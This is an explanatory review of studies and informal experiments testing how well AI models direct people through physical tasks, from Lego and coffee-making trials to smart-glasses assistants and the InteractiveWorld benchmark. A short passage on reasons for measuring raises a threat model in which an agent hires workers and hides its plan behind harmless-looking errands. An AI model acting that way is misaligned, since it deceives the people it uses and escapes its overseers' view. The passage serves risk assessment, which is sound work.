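# Tests of whether AI models can direct people to act in the physical world

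## What it means for a model to direct a person

An AI model can change the physical world without a robot by telling a person what to do. Researchers have begun to test how well models do this. In a typical test, the model gives a person instructions, using either some images or sound from their surroundings or only the text they exchange. The person follows the instructions, and the researchers check for the intended physical result, such as a drink on the table or a usable ultrasound image. The tests come from several fields that use different names for the same roles, so the terms need to be defined first.

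For example, a woman might lean her phone against a wall so that the camera shows a bicycle frame, a loose saddle and a clamp. A model on the phone tells her to fit the rails of the saddle into the groove of the clamp, but they won't go in. The model, which receives the camera's pictures, tells her to loosen the two nuts, and the rails drop into place. *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003) gives nearly the same exchange between two people, a novice repairing a bicycle and a helper, whose role the model takes in this example.

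The *director* is the party, human or AI, that chooses the next step and tells someone else to take it. The *follower* is the person who carries out the instructions. The term "director" comes from psychology. *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) uses it for someone who tells a partner how to build a Lego model. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), which presents a simulated environment for testing AI assistants, uses the related term "guided human" for a person who works out alone how to turn free-form advice into actions. That description fits most followers reasonably well. For example, a follower told to "loosen the nuts" still has to find a wrench and know which way to turn it.

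*Directive capability* is the ability to bring about a physical goal by telling people what to do. *Persuasive capability* is the ability to make people believe or do what they otherwise would not. A model could have one without much of the other. The woman with the saddle needs no persuading, while a chatbot that collects donations has to persuade people but explain nothing harder than where to click. *Compliance* means that the follower does what the director asked, whether or not the instruction was good. If the model names the wrong nut and the woman loosens it, she has complied fully even though the model has directed her badly.

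### Who holds the goal

*Uplift* is how much better people do at their own goal with AI than with ordinary resources such as a manual or a web search. Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025) measured something like this in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*. Twelve participants made tea, sandwiches and a quesadilla and applied a tourniquet, sometimes with an AI guide in a headset, sometimes with paper instructions and sometimes with neither. On first attempts they succeeded 70% of the time with the guide, 29% with paper and 20% unaided. The uplift is the 41-point difference between the guide and paper, though this is a rough figure because there were so few participants. They knew the goal of each task, and the guide helped them reach it.

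In an uplift study, a person consults the AI in pursuit of their own goal. In a direction study, someone else, perhaps a tester or a company, gives the AI an objective, and the AI directs a follower to do the physical work. The follower either doesn't know the objective or has no stake in it, and the model need not want anything. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes among the party that supplies the objective and the authority, the model, and the people whom the system's actions affect. A follower can belong to the first group or the last.

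A transcript may reveal little about whether a model is directing a person or helping her with her own goal. Suppose a model tells a woman how to fix a loose bicycle saddle. If the bicycle is hers and she wants to ride it to work, the model serves her goal, and a study of her would measure uplift. If a rental firm has given the model the job of getting the bicycle back on the road by six o'clock, and the woman is a passer-by who agreed to spare ten minutes, the model is directing her, though every word could be the same. The two cases differ when she gets bored and decides that tape will hold the saddle well enough. If the bicycle is hers, she has changed her own goal, and the model can warn her and leave it there. If the job is the firm's, the model has failed unless it can get her to go back to the clamp. A workable way to classify a study is by whose change of mind would change the scoring.

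Results on direction do not carry over to uplift, or the reverse. If a professional mechanic takes the passer-by's place, direction will succeed nearly every time, but with no uplift, because the mechanic never needed the help. A motivated learner, meanwhile, can gain a lot from a mediocre model by asking good questions and ignoring bad answers. *Reality Copilot* (2026), which describes a voice-operated headset assistant, gives the example of a student who asks for guidance while soldering a circuit. The same model might do badly if it had to direct the whole job through somebody who did only what they were told. A test of direction therefore has to control for followers who guess the goal and fill in missing steps, and it needs a human director for comparison.

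### The observe-instruct-check loop

Directing a person is a repeated process. The director observes the scene, chooses a step and tells the follower what to do. The follower acts, and the director checks the result, then either goes on to the next step or corrects the error.

Clark and Krych filmed this loop in pairs of Stanford students. Each pair built ten models of six to eight Lego blocks, and only the director could see the finished original. In one exchange, the director asked for a short blue block and the builder picked one up. The director looked at it and only then explained where it went. After the builder placed it, the director looked again and started on the next block. The builder said nothing throughout. Much of the checking happened before there was an error to fix. Builders often held a block just above where they thought it belonged and waited for a reaction, and directors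 could correct its position mid-sentence. This hovering made up about 40% of the builders' actions that Clark and Krych coded in detail.

The headset guide that Bellos and colleagues built runs the same loop in software. A camera supplies the wearer's view, and a recognition program estimates which step the wearer is on. A central controller compares that step with a stored plan of the task, and a speech program reads out the instruction. If the wearer takes a step out of order or spends too long on one, the controller starts a conversation to find out what is wrong. The plan comes from a library that people prepared in advance, whereas a general-purpose model in the rental-firm story would also have to devise the plan.

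In the Lego experiment, live conversation made the loop more accurate, and letting the director see the builder's workspace made it faster. Builders who worked from taped instructions, which they could rewind as often as they liked, got 39% of the Lego models wrong. Pairs who could talk, but whose director could not see the blocks, got 5% wrong. When the director could see the workspace, pairs needed 90 seconds per model instead of 194, but accuracy hardly changed, with five faulty models with the view and seven without, out of 280. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

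That probably understates the value of sight in harder work. A student can describe a blue block in the wrong place, but a novice who has never seen a properly seated clamp won't know to mention one that is badly seated.

*Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2013) helps explain what live video adds to a still photo. A director who can see the work can judge how far the task has got, and so what to say next. The director can also judge whether the follower understood the last instruction or needs it rephrased. In the paper's experiments, immediate visual feedback helped with both. A photo shows progress only at the moment it was taken, which is enough for things that don't change, such as a part number or a finished joint. It is much less useful for checking understanding, because it can't convey hesitation and may arrive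 after the follower has done damage with the wrong tool. The follower also decides when to take it, so the director may never see errors the follower doesn't suspect. Text alone gives the director even less information, because the director learns only what the follower thinks to report, and the follower has to stop working to type.

*Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (2004) summarises earlier research in which people working side by side consistently did better than people using communication tools, while results for video links were mixed. The camera's view seems to matter. The paper cites a robot-building task in which a wide view of the work area helped instructors more than a narrow view from the worker's head. The director can also send images to the follower. *Generative Tutorial* (2026) tested a prototype that generates images of the intended result and short demonstration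 videos, both set in the user's own workspace. The prototype improved the quality of the work in a study with 24 participants and four tasks.

### The stages of success and their arithmetic

To get something done through a stranger, a model has to find a person, get their agreement and give them correct instructions. The person then has to carry out those instructions correctly. Bellos and colleagues sort errors within a step into wrong actions (stirring instead of folding), wrong objects (salt for sugar) and wrong states (eggs beaten too long), and a person can make any of these even when the instruction is good. Somebody also has to notice the errors while there is still time to fix them.

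The last stage matters more than it looks. Suppose that a job has ten steps, that each goes right 95% of the time, and that a single uncorrected error ruins the result. The chance that all ten go right is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, which is about 60%. Now suppose that the director catches and repairs four errors in five. The rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 1% per step, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time. In general, with *n* steps, an error rate *e* per step and a share *r* of errors repaired, the chance of success is

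(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ

Without repair, a director would succeed 90% of the time only if each step went right about 99% of the time. The gap widens as tasks get longer, and at thirty steps the same two directors succeed 21% and 74% of the time.

Human pairs seem to do better than four in five. In the Lego experiment, builders misplaced 12.5% of blocks when they worked from taped instructions and 0.8% when they could talk to the director. Live talk therefore removed about fifteen in sixteen errors, though some of that reduction must come from clearer explanations rather than repair. *Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested current models by having them guide simulated followers, which are programs that play the person receiving instructions. In the cooking simulator, five frontier models correctly identified between 78% and 86% of the errors that the researchers had planted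 when the response delay was short and fixed, and between 61% and 68% when each model's real delay counted.

For Claude Opus 5.5 the drop was from 86% to 64%. On the generous assumption that every error the model spots is then repaired, this lowers the success rate on the ten-step job above from 93% to 83%. Zheng and colleagues also report that a warning may arrive after the user has already acted, which is too late if the error can't be undone. With the short fixed delay, the same model was the best of those tested across cooking, household chores and phone settings, and got 53.5% of tasks done within the time limit. The followers in these tests were not people, and they spoke to the assistant much more often than human participants did in a comparison, which may give a model more information than it would get in a real kitchen.

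The formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't always true. At an error rate of 12.5% per block, independent errors would have spoiled about 55% of the taped Lego models, but the errors clustered and spoiled only 39%. Some tapes led to errors in 3% of blocks, while one led to errors in 53%. When Clark and Krych gave that worst tape to a second builder, he got 47% wrong, so most of the fault lay with the director. An average success rate therefore doesn't show whether a director is dependable on some jobs and unreliable on others, and a single completed job shows even less. Zhu and Cai argue more generally that a demonstration establishes that a system can do something, but not how often it will.

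A model that fails to find a person or get their agreement can usually try again, which improves its odds. If one person in four agrees, and the job then succeeds 90% of the time, asking one person works only about 23% of the time. Asking ten people raises the chance that at least one agrees to 94%, and the chance that the job gets done to about 85%. A refusal does little harm unless the person also raises the alarm, but a ruined part or a spoiled sample may end the job. Many tests start with volunteers who have already turned up and agreed to take part, so they measure almost nothing about persuasion.

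### Reasons for measuring it

The most ordinary reason to test whether models can direct people is that good direction is useful. *Collaboration in Performance of Physical Tasks* found that people repaired a bicycle faster and more accurately when a remote expert helped them, and experts are scarce. Bellos and colleagues have battlefield medicine in mind as well as cooking. But the same help would serve someone who wants to do harm and lacks the skill. Written instructions for a dangerous procedure leave out much of what an experienced person knows, and a model that watches the work and corrects it might supply some of what is missing. Whether it can is a question about uplift, since the goal is the person's own, and laboratory trials with novices are the main attempt to answer it.

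The other worry is that agents, AI systems that use software tools to pursue an objective over many steps, could direct people. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026), a survey, treats guidance to the wearer as one way for an agent to carry out a planned step when its tools and connected devices cannot. In that case the wearer is also the customer, but an agent that can only send messages and payments could hire a worker to carry out physical steps. An evaluation that scores only what the agent can do through software would miss this. The workers might not notice much either, because the agent can keep the whole plan to itself and give each of them one harmless-looking errand.

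## A person follows a chatbot's instructions to make coffee

Making coffee became a test for machines because Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, predicted that robots would never manage it. Gunz (2026), in *The robot coffee test*, dates the prediction to 2007. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, an account of a workshop on artificial general intelligence, turned the prediction into a test with rules. A robot starts at the door of an ordinary home that it has never entered. It has to knock, explain why it is there, find the kitchen and what it needs to make coffee, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask the householder questions, but she may not help physically. The robot has to combine seeing, talking, planning and handling objects to reach one goal, and it has to discover the problems as well as solve them. The proposer guessed that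 a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

Robots still have trouble with unfamiliar homes. According to Epoch AI, a research institute, most demonstrations show robots tuned for particular tasks in particular settings. But Wozniak's test requires two abilities, deciding what to do and physically doing it, and a person can provide the second. The test then measures how well a language model decides what to do.

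In late 2025 a man in London tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, could direct him to make a cup of coffee in his flat. He told it that he would send photos of his surroundings and follow basic directions, such as going through a door or pushing a button. He would ask about anything more advanced, and he wouldn't do anything stupid or dangerous. He picked that model because it was free and already on his phone. He posted the exchange online with commentary.

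### From the front door to the cup

The model first asked him which way the kitchen was. He replied that it had to work that out by directing him, so it sent him down the hallway to take a photo from under a lamp. In the photo, it picked out what looked like a washing machine through a doorway on the left. He went through the door he thought it meant and found his living room, which the model called a bedroom. The next two rooms it chose were a bathroom and what it called another bedroom. It then sent him back to the lamp and on past a doorway. These directions were inconsistent with its earlier ones, but he took a few steps forward and sent another photo, in which the model spotted an opening on the right that led to the kitchen.

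He thinks the "washing machine" was a lab coat hanging on a door. A reader suggested that the model had seen the fridge through the kitchen doorway, and that he had gone through the wrong door. He disagreed because the model had told him to take the doorway on his left, and because its later directions would make no more sense if the reader were right. If the reader is right, the model located the kitchen from the second photo but then sent him the wrong way with a badly worded instruction. The photos don't show which explanation is correct. A director watching live video could have stopped him at the doorway.

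In the kitchen, the model said there was a kettle and a coffee maker where he could see neither. It later mistook a saucepan by the dish rack for an electric kettle, a Thermos mug for a French press and a jar of cocoa for instant coffee. It caught the cocoa mistake itself because it had asked for a photo of the jar before going on. It didn't ask for a photo of the saucepan, and recognised it only several steps later, when he sent a picture and asked whether this was the kettle. It then had him photograph the same spot again, mistook the sun's glare for steam, concluded that he might not own a kettle, and told him to boil the water in the saucepan. His kettle was on a part of the counter that none of his photos had shown.

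The stove was the most dangerous part. The model told him to push in a knob, turn it and expect a click and a flame. He reported that he could hear gas but saw no flame. The model correctly told him to turn it off immediately, but then told him the stove needed a lighter, when in fact it had an ignition button. He found a lighter. The pan was on the front right burner, but the model misidentified it as the back right, so he lit that one with nothing on it. When he reported the flame, the model told him that the water was now heating. He gave up and moved the pan. The water boiled, he added milk and sugar on his own initiative, and he judged the coffee perfectly okay.

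He thought the model tended to work with things it had already seen rather than look around. It tried the doors it had already seen before looking for others, and it stopped looking for a kettle once it had a pan. A person walking down that hallway would have glimpsed the kitchen door. The model needed a separate message for every look, so choosing the right ones mattered more, yet it never requested a few wide shots of the kitchen. He also noticed that it made no mistakes about objects that were the main subject of a photo. Wide shots on arrival and a close-up of each object before using it would probably have prevented several of the errors without any improvement in the model's ability to interpret images, but he didn't try prompting it to work that way.

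### Where the follower helped

*Goal leakage* occurs when the follower knows or guesses the goal and supplies steps the director did not give. It was hard to avoid here because the follower had set the goal himself. He acknowledged where he thought he had cheated in the model's favour, and some of these instances matter more than others.

The most important thing he did without being told was move the pan onto the burner that was on. The model gave no sign of noticing that the burner was heating nothing. It might eventually have worked out the problem when the pan never boiled, but without his correction the test would probably have failed. His few steps forward in the hallway were nearly as important. Someone who followed the instructions more strictly would have asked which doorway the model meant and might have ended up back in the bathroom. With a limit on time or messages, that alone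 could have ended the test.

His other help made less difference. He sent an extra photo from further inside the kitchen and mentioned that there was no kettle in the pictures, but the model then wrongly identified one anyway. When instructed to try other cupboards, he photographed an open shelf that happened to hold the coffee. He thinks he would have shown that shelf first in any case, so this probably saved a few messages without changing the outcome. He also worked the lighter's awkward locking slider without instructions from the model. Whether the milk and sugar count as help depends on the goal. Under Foresight Institute's rules, the coffee has to suit the householder, and he doesn't like it black, so the model didn't complete the task.

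At other times the follower was less helpful than an ordinary person would be. He refused to say what sort of coffee he usually made, and he claimed not to know what the base of a kettle was. One reader wanted him to give the model no benefit of the doubt, and not even ask clarifying questions, because he was standing in for a robot. That seems right for testing a robot's planning software but too strict for testing whether a model can direct people, because people do ask what an instruction means. The larger problem is that he knew the goal, and the way to fix that is to redesign the test rather than to have the follower try harder to ignore what he knows.

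### A time estimate from one kitchen

Another reader tried to measure the model's performance against human working time, as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, does. METR rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The reader counted three mistakes that the model could not have recovered from without help: getting lost between the rooms, confusing the two burners and, at the very end, identifying as milk bottles objects that were probably something else, perhaps salt. He guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes to make coffee with milk and sugar in an unfamiliar home, which gives one failure per 2.3 minutes of human work.

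If failures arrive at a constant rate and independently of one another, the chance of getting through *t* minutes without one is

e^(−3*t*/7)

The chance of going *t* minutes without a failure falls to a half at *t* = (7 ln 2)/3, or about 1.6 minutes. The reader had Claude work out the 95% interval, which runs from 33 seconds to 8 minutes. It is wide because three failures in one run are consistent with an average of anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 per run. The reader also checked a more favorable figure, 20 minutes. If that were the true length, a run this short would produce three or more failures only 0.2% of the time.

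The arithmetic is sound, but the reader himself called the data extremely bad. The interval accounts for chance within a single run at a fixed error rate, but not for the choice of home, follower or judge. This flat had a confusing hallway, and a studio flat would have removed one of the three failures. The number of failures is also a matter of opinion. Leaving out the doubtful milk bottles gives two failures and raises the estimate to 2.4 minutes, while adding the unlit gas to the original three gives four and lowers it to 1.2. The seven minutes is also a guess, since nobody timed it, and the estimate changes in proportion to it.

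The method may still be worth keeping. A pass-or-fail test yields one result per run, but if a helper gets the model past each failure, testers can record several failures in the same run. They would need to repeat the test in many kitchens, though, and decide in advance what counts as a failure.

### Reruns in other homes

Readers repeated the experiment with other models. One reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro guided him through making a decent coffee with no real mistakes, in an apartment smaller and tidier than the London flat. He also tried Claude Opus 4.5, which did worse, but didn't finish that run. After reading the Gemini transcript, the Londoner thought the model had mostly recognised objects better than he could, although a door reflected in a mirror had confused it.

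With instructions from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another reader made coffee in six minutes. The model's only plausible failure was not telling him to open the kettle before turning on the tap, which it corrected when he asked how to get the water in. It also sent him to the wrong place for cups, although the right cabinet had already been in view, and never checked that the sugar container held sugar.

This surprised a third reader, because Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 had both failed badly when he tried them. He thought their vision was much better than Sonnet 4.5's and that their remaining problem was reasoning. In one case the model kept telling him to press a button on the espresso machine that wasn't the power button. When the machine didn't start, the model suggested that he report the fault to the owner, although he owned the machine himself.

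Under the constant-rate formula, a model as weak as Sonnet 4.5 is estimated to be would have about a 5% chance of going seven minutes without a failure. A clean run is some evidence of a better model, but only if the kitchens are about equally hard, and these differed in difficulty. The GPT-5.5 tester's kitchen was next to his front door, so his run left out the part that had gone worst in London. An espresso machine is harder to use than a kettle and a jar of instant coffee. Several readers believed that Claude models have weaker vision than their rivals, which would fit the results, but each result is a single trial, and nobody tested the successful models in the kitchen where the others had failed.

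Another test gives a separate reason to doubt that the hallway problem has gone away. Blueprint-Bench 2, made by the company Andon Labs, has models draw floor plans from photographs of apartments. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, listed GPT-5.5 first among twelve models, with a score of 0.362 for how well the connections between rooms matched the real layout. A model that struggles to infer a layout from photos could still score highly on a test in which the kitchen is the first room it sees.

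None of these runs included a human director. One reader, who sometimes gives technical support for industrial equipment, thought that a moderately skilled person could beat Claude, but by less than one might expect. He had once told a customer to check that the cables on an enclosure were properly connected, without listing the three that should have been there, and it took them twenty minutes to discover that the network cable was missing. Another reader offered to direct a run, but wanted it done over text and photos so that the comparison would be fair. This reader also preferred that a Briton do the directing, because a Briton would recognise the brand of coffee.

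*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) is a controlled comparison of language models and people steering a small wheeled robot around a building to deliver butter. Both used the same short list of commands for driving, turning, taking photos and sending messages. The three people, who didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance, had an average success rate of 95%, compared with 40% for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had only five attempts at each of six tasks, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the failures resemble the one in the London hallway. Models planned straight routes that ignored walls, and Claude Opus 4.1, trying to get a better view of a bag, turned the robot back and forth until it lost track of its position. The models all date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

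### The robot-arm proposal

An older proposal, from when ChatGPT was new, replaces the person with a robotic claw arm over a table of objects, so that the follower has no discretion. The model receives a written goal, a list of the arm's commands and a picture of the table. It issues one command at a time, such as moving forward six inches or closing the claw, and gets a new picture after each. An invalid command produces an error message and no movement. The model issues a final command to declare the task finished, and the researchers then check the table. In the proposer's example, the model must sort twelve cubes and pyramids into four numbered buckets by shape and colour.

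People would take the same test by typing the same commands, so their nimbler hands would give them no advantage. Their attempts would also confirm that the arm can do the job and that the instructions make sense. A reader tried a quick text-only version, asking ChatGPT and later GPT-4 to move a banana onto a book by giving coordinates for a claw. ChatGPT never succeeded, and GPT-4 came close but kept causing collisions with the book. It turned out that the reader had placed the banana and the book so that they overlapped at the start. GPT-4 still failed after he moved them apart, but a person trying the puzzle first would probably have caught the mistake.

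Berman, Ilie and colleagues have since let several language models control a range of robots, including a robotic arm, using commands at different levels of abstraction (*Claude plays robotics*, 2026).

The proposer foresaw the objection that a model might plan well but fail because it sees badly. He answered it with a version of the test for a team of two. The first member, a human or an AI, knows the goal but can't see the table. The second is always a human, who sees the table but knows neither the goal nor whether the partner is an AI. On each turn the first member either moves the arm or asks a question from a fixed list, such as what is under the claw. The second answers the question or, after a move, describes where things are. The list is short so that the first member can't state the goal and let the second do the thinking.

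A test with coloured blocks, fixed commands and a follower who doesn't know the goal would avoid many of the problems in London. The Londoner moved the pan because he knew that the water had to boil, and someone who doesn't know the goal can't make that kind of correction. Coloured blocks help hide the goal, which a jar of coffee beside a mug would reveal. Fixed commands prevent the follower from only partly obeying an instruction. A person also does the looking, so if the model still got lost, misread images could not be the cause. In London, nobody can tell whether the confusion in the hallway came from misreading the photos or from a poor mental map of the flat.

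But the proposal as written doesn't test whether a model can direct people, because the arm does the moving and the second member only reports. To test that, the person would have to replace the arm and carry out the commands without knowing their purpose. Even then, with a fixed list of commands, the model wouldn't have to describe actions in words a stranger would understand, which is what the support engineer spent his twenty minutes on. The fixed list would also prevent the follower from volunteering that the kettle is a saucepan, as most people would in a real kitchen. The proposer admitted that the list of questions would be hard to get right, since it has to let the first member learn enough about the table to succeed without making the task trivial.

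## Smart-glasses assistants, with real and simulated wearers

In the London flat, the model received only the photos the follower chose to take, and none showed his kettle. Smart glasses supply egocentric video from a camera on the wearer's head, which shows the director roughly what the wearer sees, and a microphone picks up what the wearer says. But this gives the director far more footage than it can study. It has to work out which moments matter, how far the wearer has got and whether this is a good time to speak.

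### From the camera to the spoken instruction

A guidance system first discards most of the video. In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) sent GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, one frame every half second, with a red dot where the wearer was looking and a close crop of the area around it. The model noted the word or object under the dot, and the system then used a second request to search the notes for signs that the wearer was struggling. In *Pro²Assist*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine head movement with movement in the picture to find the moments when the wearer is likely to need help. For example, a person making tea moves her head around while she looks for the water bottle and keeps her head still while she pours.

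The system then has to recognise the step, which often takes more than one picture. Tilting a cup to pour looks much like lifting it again afterwards, and putting a tea bag into a mug looks much like steeping it. Xu and colleagues' system tells the first pair apart by following the hands over a short stretch of video. For the tea bag, it uses stored knowledge of the recipe and a record of the steps already done. If the bag has already gone in, the wearer must be steeping it. With these additions, the system identified steps 25% more accurately than the best existing system they compared it with.

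Bellos and colleagues tried two ways of recognising which step the wearer was on. In the first, a program described the scene in words and a language model matched the description to a list of steps. The second used a small image classifier trained on the same tasks used in the test. The classifier was more accurate, but they recorded every session in one room, so they did not test it in an unfamiliar kitchen. The descriptive method needs no training for a new task, which is closer to what a system that directs people through any task would have to do.

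A guide can do harm by giving the correct step at the wrong moment. Xu and colleagues' system checks each new judgement against previous ones so that a single misread frame doesn't trigger an interruption. In their user study, 18 of the 20 participants found the system useful, though this measures opinion rather than task success. Danry and colleagues, whose 36 participants read difficult passages, decided after pilot tests to withhold all help until the reader had finished. That works for reading, but someone using a gas stove may need help before they finish. Danry and colleagues' system also took an average of 4.1 seconds to get from a glance to available help, which is long enough for someone to make a mistake while cooking.

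The last step is to say something the wearer can act on. The assistant in *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asks a short question when the wearer's request is unclear, such as whether they mean the piece on the left or the one near the corner. A director also has to notice when its own instruction is vague, as with the doorway in London, but the system depends on the follower to ask in that case.

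### Twelve people with a headset guide

Bellos and colleagues tested twelve people aged 19 to 29, all from one American university. Each participant did every task with the headset, with paper instructions and unaided. The order varied, so some people used the headset first and others used it after some practice.

Participants succeeded on 70% of first attempts with the guide and 29% with paper. They got 16.4% of steps wrong with the guide, 18.4% with paper and 38.8% with neither. The guide therefore more than doubled paper's success rate while barely reducing the share of steps done wrong. If every error did equal damage, error rates that close should produce similar success rates. The guide may have caught the errors that would have ruined the task and missed the harmless ones, or the errors may have been concentrated in fewer sessions. The gap in success rates could also be luck, since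 there were only 48 first attempts across the three conditions and the study reports no significance test.

First attempts were also slowest with the guide, averaging 187 seconds, compared with 144 with paper and 106 unaided. The extra time would matter much more for an urgent task, such as applying a tourniquet, than for making a sandwich.

People who first tried a task unaided and then used the guide succeeded every time, without errors. Those who started with the guide later managed 67% of tasks on their own, compared with 50% for those who started with paper. Bellos and colleagues take this as a sign that the guide teaches. It may, but the groups are again tiny. Such learning is a problem when testing how well a model directs people, because a follower who remembers the last attempt needs less direction on the next one.

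Participants rated the guide 3.1 out of 5 overall and gave their lowest rating, 2.7, to the relevance of its answers. One part of the system ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, so a guide built on a current model might do much better.

### A model that plays the wearer

Comparing twelve models on 120 tasks this way would take 1,440 sessions, each with a person who had never seen the task. *InteractiveWorld*, from Meta and Duke University, uses a simulated follower instead. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro plays the wearer of the glasses inside a simulated building, and the model under test directs it.

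The director receives still frames from the wearer's viewpoint and anything the wearer says. On each turn it can stay silent, give an instruction, point out a mistake or declare the task finished. The follower turns an instruction into one of 36 commands, such as grab, open or pour. The simulator carries out the command and renders the new view for the director's next turn.

The follower is prompted to cooperate and to follow the director's instructions faithfully. It doesn't have the answer key. If it can't tell which object the director means, it must ask one short question instead of acting. Other rules forbid it to help in the ways the Londoner helped his model. When the task is to choose between two suppliers' offers, the follower may not read, count or calculate. When the task is to find a lost object, it may not decide where to look, and it can't pick up the object until the object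 is in view. In planning tasks, it is given the desired outcome but may not devise, reorder or repair the plan.

These rules deal with goal leakage by forbidding the follower to use what it knows, a restriction that a person would find hard to obey. When the developers tested the rules, the follower completed none of the tasks without help and all of them with a perfect director. The developers also reran any session in which the follower gave away a material part of the answer.

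Success depends on the state of the simulated building, not on either model's statements. For example, one task passes only if a stray sock ends up with a towel inside a closed, running washing machine. Conditions that already held at the start earn no credit. When the director declares the task finished, the world freezes and a program checks its state. The session doesn't end automatically when the goal is reached, because a director could then succeed by trying options until one worked. Requiring the declaration also tests whether the director can recognize that the task is done, which matters when nobody else is there to check.

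### Scores and failures

The 120 tasks fall into six groups of 20. In a guidance task, the director might lead a new laboratory worker through putting away 14 bottles of chemicals and clearing up broken glass. In a planning task, it might schedule a meal for guests with different allergies, using one oven and one pan. In accessibility tasks, the follower receives no images, to simulate a blind person. Decision tasks require a choice based on what the camera shows, prevention tasks require a warning before the wearer makes a mistake, and finding tasks involve looking for lost objects. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each director in *InteractiveWorld* fully completed.

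| Director | All | Guidance | Planning | Accessibility | Decision | Prevention | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 85 | 50 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 70 | 30 | 35 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 31.7 | 20 | 25 | 35 | 55 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.8 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 70 | 15 | 25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 65 | 25 | 20 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 30.0 | 15 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 25 |
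| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.3 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 35 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.2 | 20 | 15 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 22.5 | 5 | 20 | 35 | 35 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8 | 10 | 10 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 0 | 10 |

Each task is worth five points of a group's score, so small differences within a group aren't meaningful. Counting only chance variation, the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5.1's overall score is about 33% to 51%. It is probably the best of the twelve models, but the next four or five can't be ranked.

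GPT-5.5 completed only 10% of the guidance tasks, although it had directed a reader through making a cup of coffee in six minutes. These tasks are longer than making coffee, and the follower won't do anything the instructions leave out. Length seems to matter, since success rates across eight of the models fell by about 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks in a group to the longest. The developers call this result provisional and note that longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

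The developers traced each of the directors' failures to the earliest mistake that led to it. In 70% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, the director had misread the scene or lost track of what had happened. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed mostly because it misread the scene, while Kimi K3 failed slightly more often because it lost track of what had happened. The remaining failures came from applying the wrong rule, making a bad plan, giving an instruction the follower couldn't carry out, or speaking at the wrong time. Counting only the earliest mistake probably overstates problems with vision relative to planning, because a director has to see before it can plan, and once it misreads a label, any later mistake goes uncounted.

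The developers also argue that clear communication is critical. The better evidence for this is that 13.6% of Claude Fable 5.1's failures began with an instruction that the follower couldn't act on. The developers also compare Claude Fable 5.1 with GLM 5.3 Flash, which had nearly the same average across nine measured abilities but scored ten points lower on communication and completed far fewer tasks. That comparison is weak because GPT-5.5 scored almost as well on communication as Claude Fable 5.1 and completed no more tasks than GLM.

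When the developers let three models keep a written memory of events, success on prevention and finding tasks rose by 5 to 15 points, but two of the models got slightly worse at planning.

Unlike the model in London, several directors asked the follower, without being prompted, to look around the room or turn a package over to show its label. Directors also wasted a lot of the follower's effort. On the accessibility tasks it completed, Claude Fable 5.1 made the follower take 6.75 times as many actions as necessary. The follower is a program, so the test would record a success even where a person might have given up after being sent back and forth across a kitchen.

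### Judging recordings

Assistants can also be judged from recordings, which takes less effort because no real or simulated follower is needed during the judging. Yang and colleagues gave the same requests to their own glasses assistant, several commercial devices and a human assistant, and recorded what happened. Four raters then scored the anonymised recordings for how well each assistant had understood the request and carried it out. Yang and colleagues avoided live sessions because differences in hardware and network connections would have been hard to separate from differences in the quality of the AI. Their system averaged about 4.7 out of 5, higher than every commercial device, and the human assistant averaged about 4.9.

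The raters didn't know which system they were watching, and all the systems faced the same requests, which makes the comparison fairer than live trials in which each person asks for something different. But the requests test how well an assistant answers its user. Examples include asking for the weather and booking a restaurant, and some devices failed by giving the forecast for the wrong city. A good rating doesn't show that a wearer could follow a sequence of instructions, or that the assistant would notice if she went wrong. The human also scored so close to the top of the scale that it would be hard to tell a good director from an excellent one by their ratings.

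The system's chess assistant comes closer to directing the wearer. One program reads the position on a real board from the camera's pictures, a chess engine picks a move, and the language model explains it to the wearer, who moves the piece. Yang and colleagues report that it gave sound advice in 98% of 50 games. They scored only the advice, so a wearer who misheard and moved the wrong knight wouldn't lower the score. The result also shows how much tools can help a model direct people, because the chess engine chose the moves.

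To measure what a recording leaves out, *InteractiveWorld* turned its 120 tasks into questions about fixed images, stopping each task just before the director had to speak. It put these questions to eight of the models. On guidance tasks, the models gave the right next instruction 44% of the time on average, but completed only 12.5% of the tasks in the simulator. That is partly because one correct instruction is only a small part of a guidance task. On decision tasks, which depend mostly on a single judgement, the averages were 65% on the fixed images and 61% in the simulator. Claude Fable 5.1 did better in the simulator (85%) than on the images (70%).

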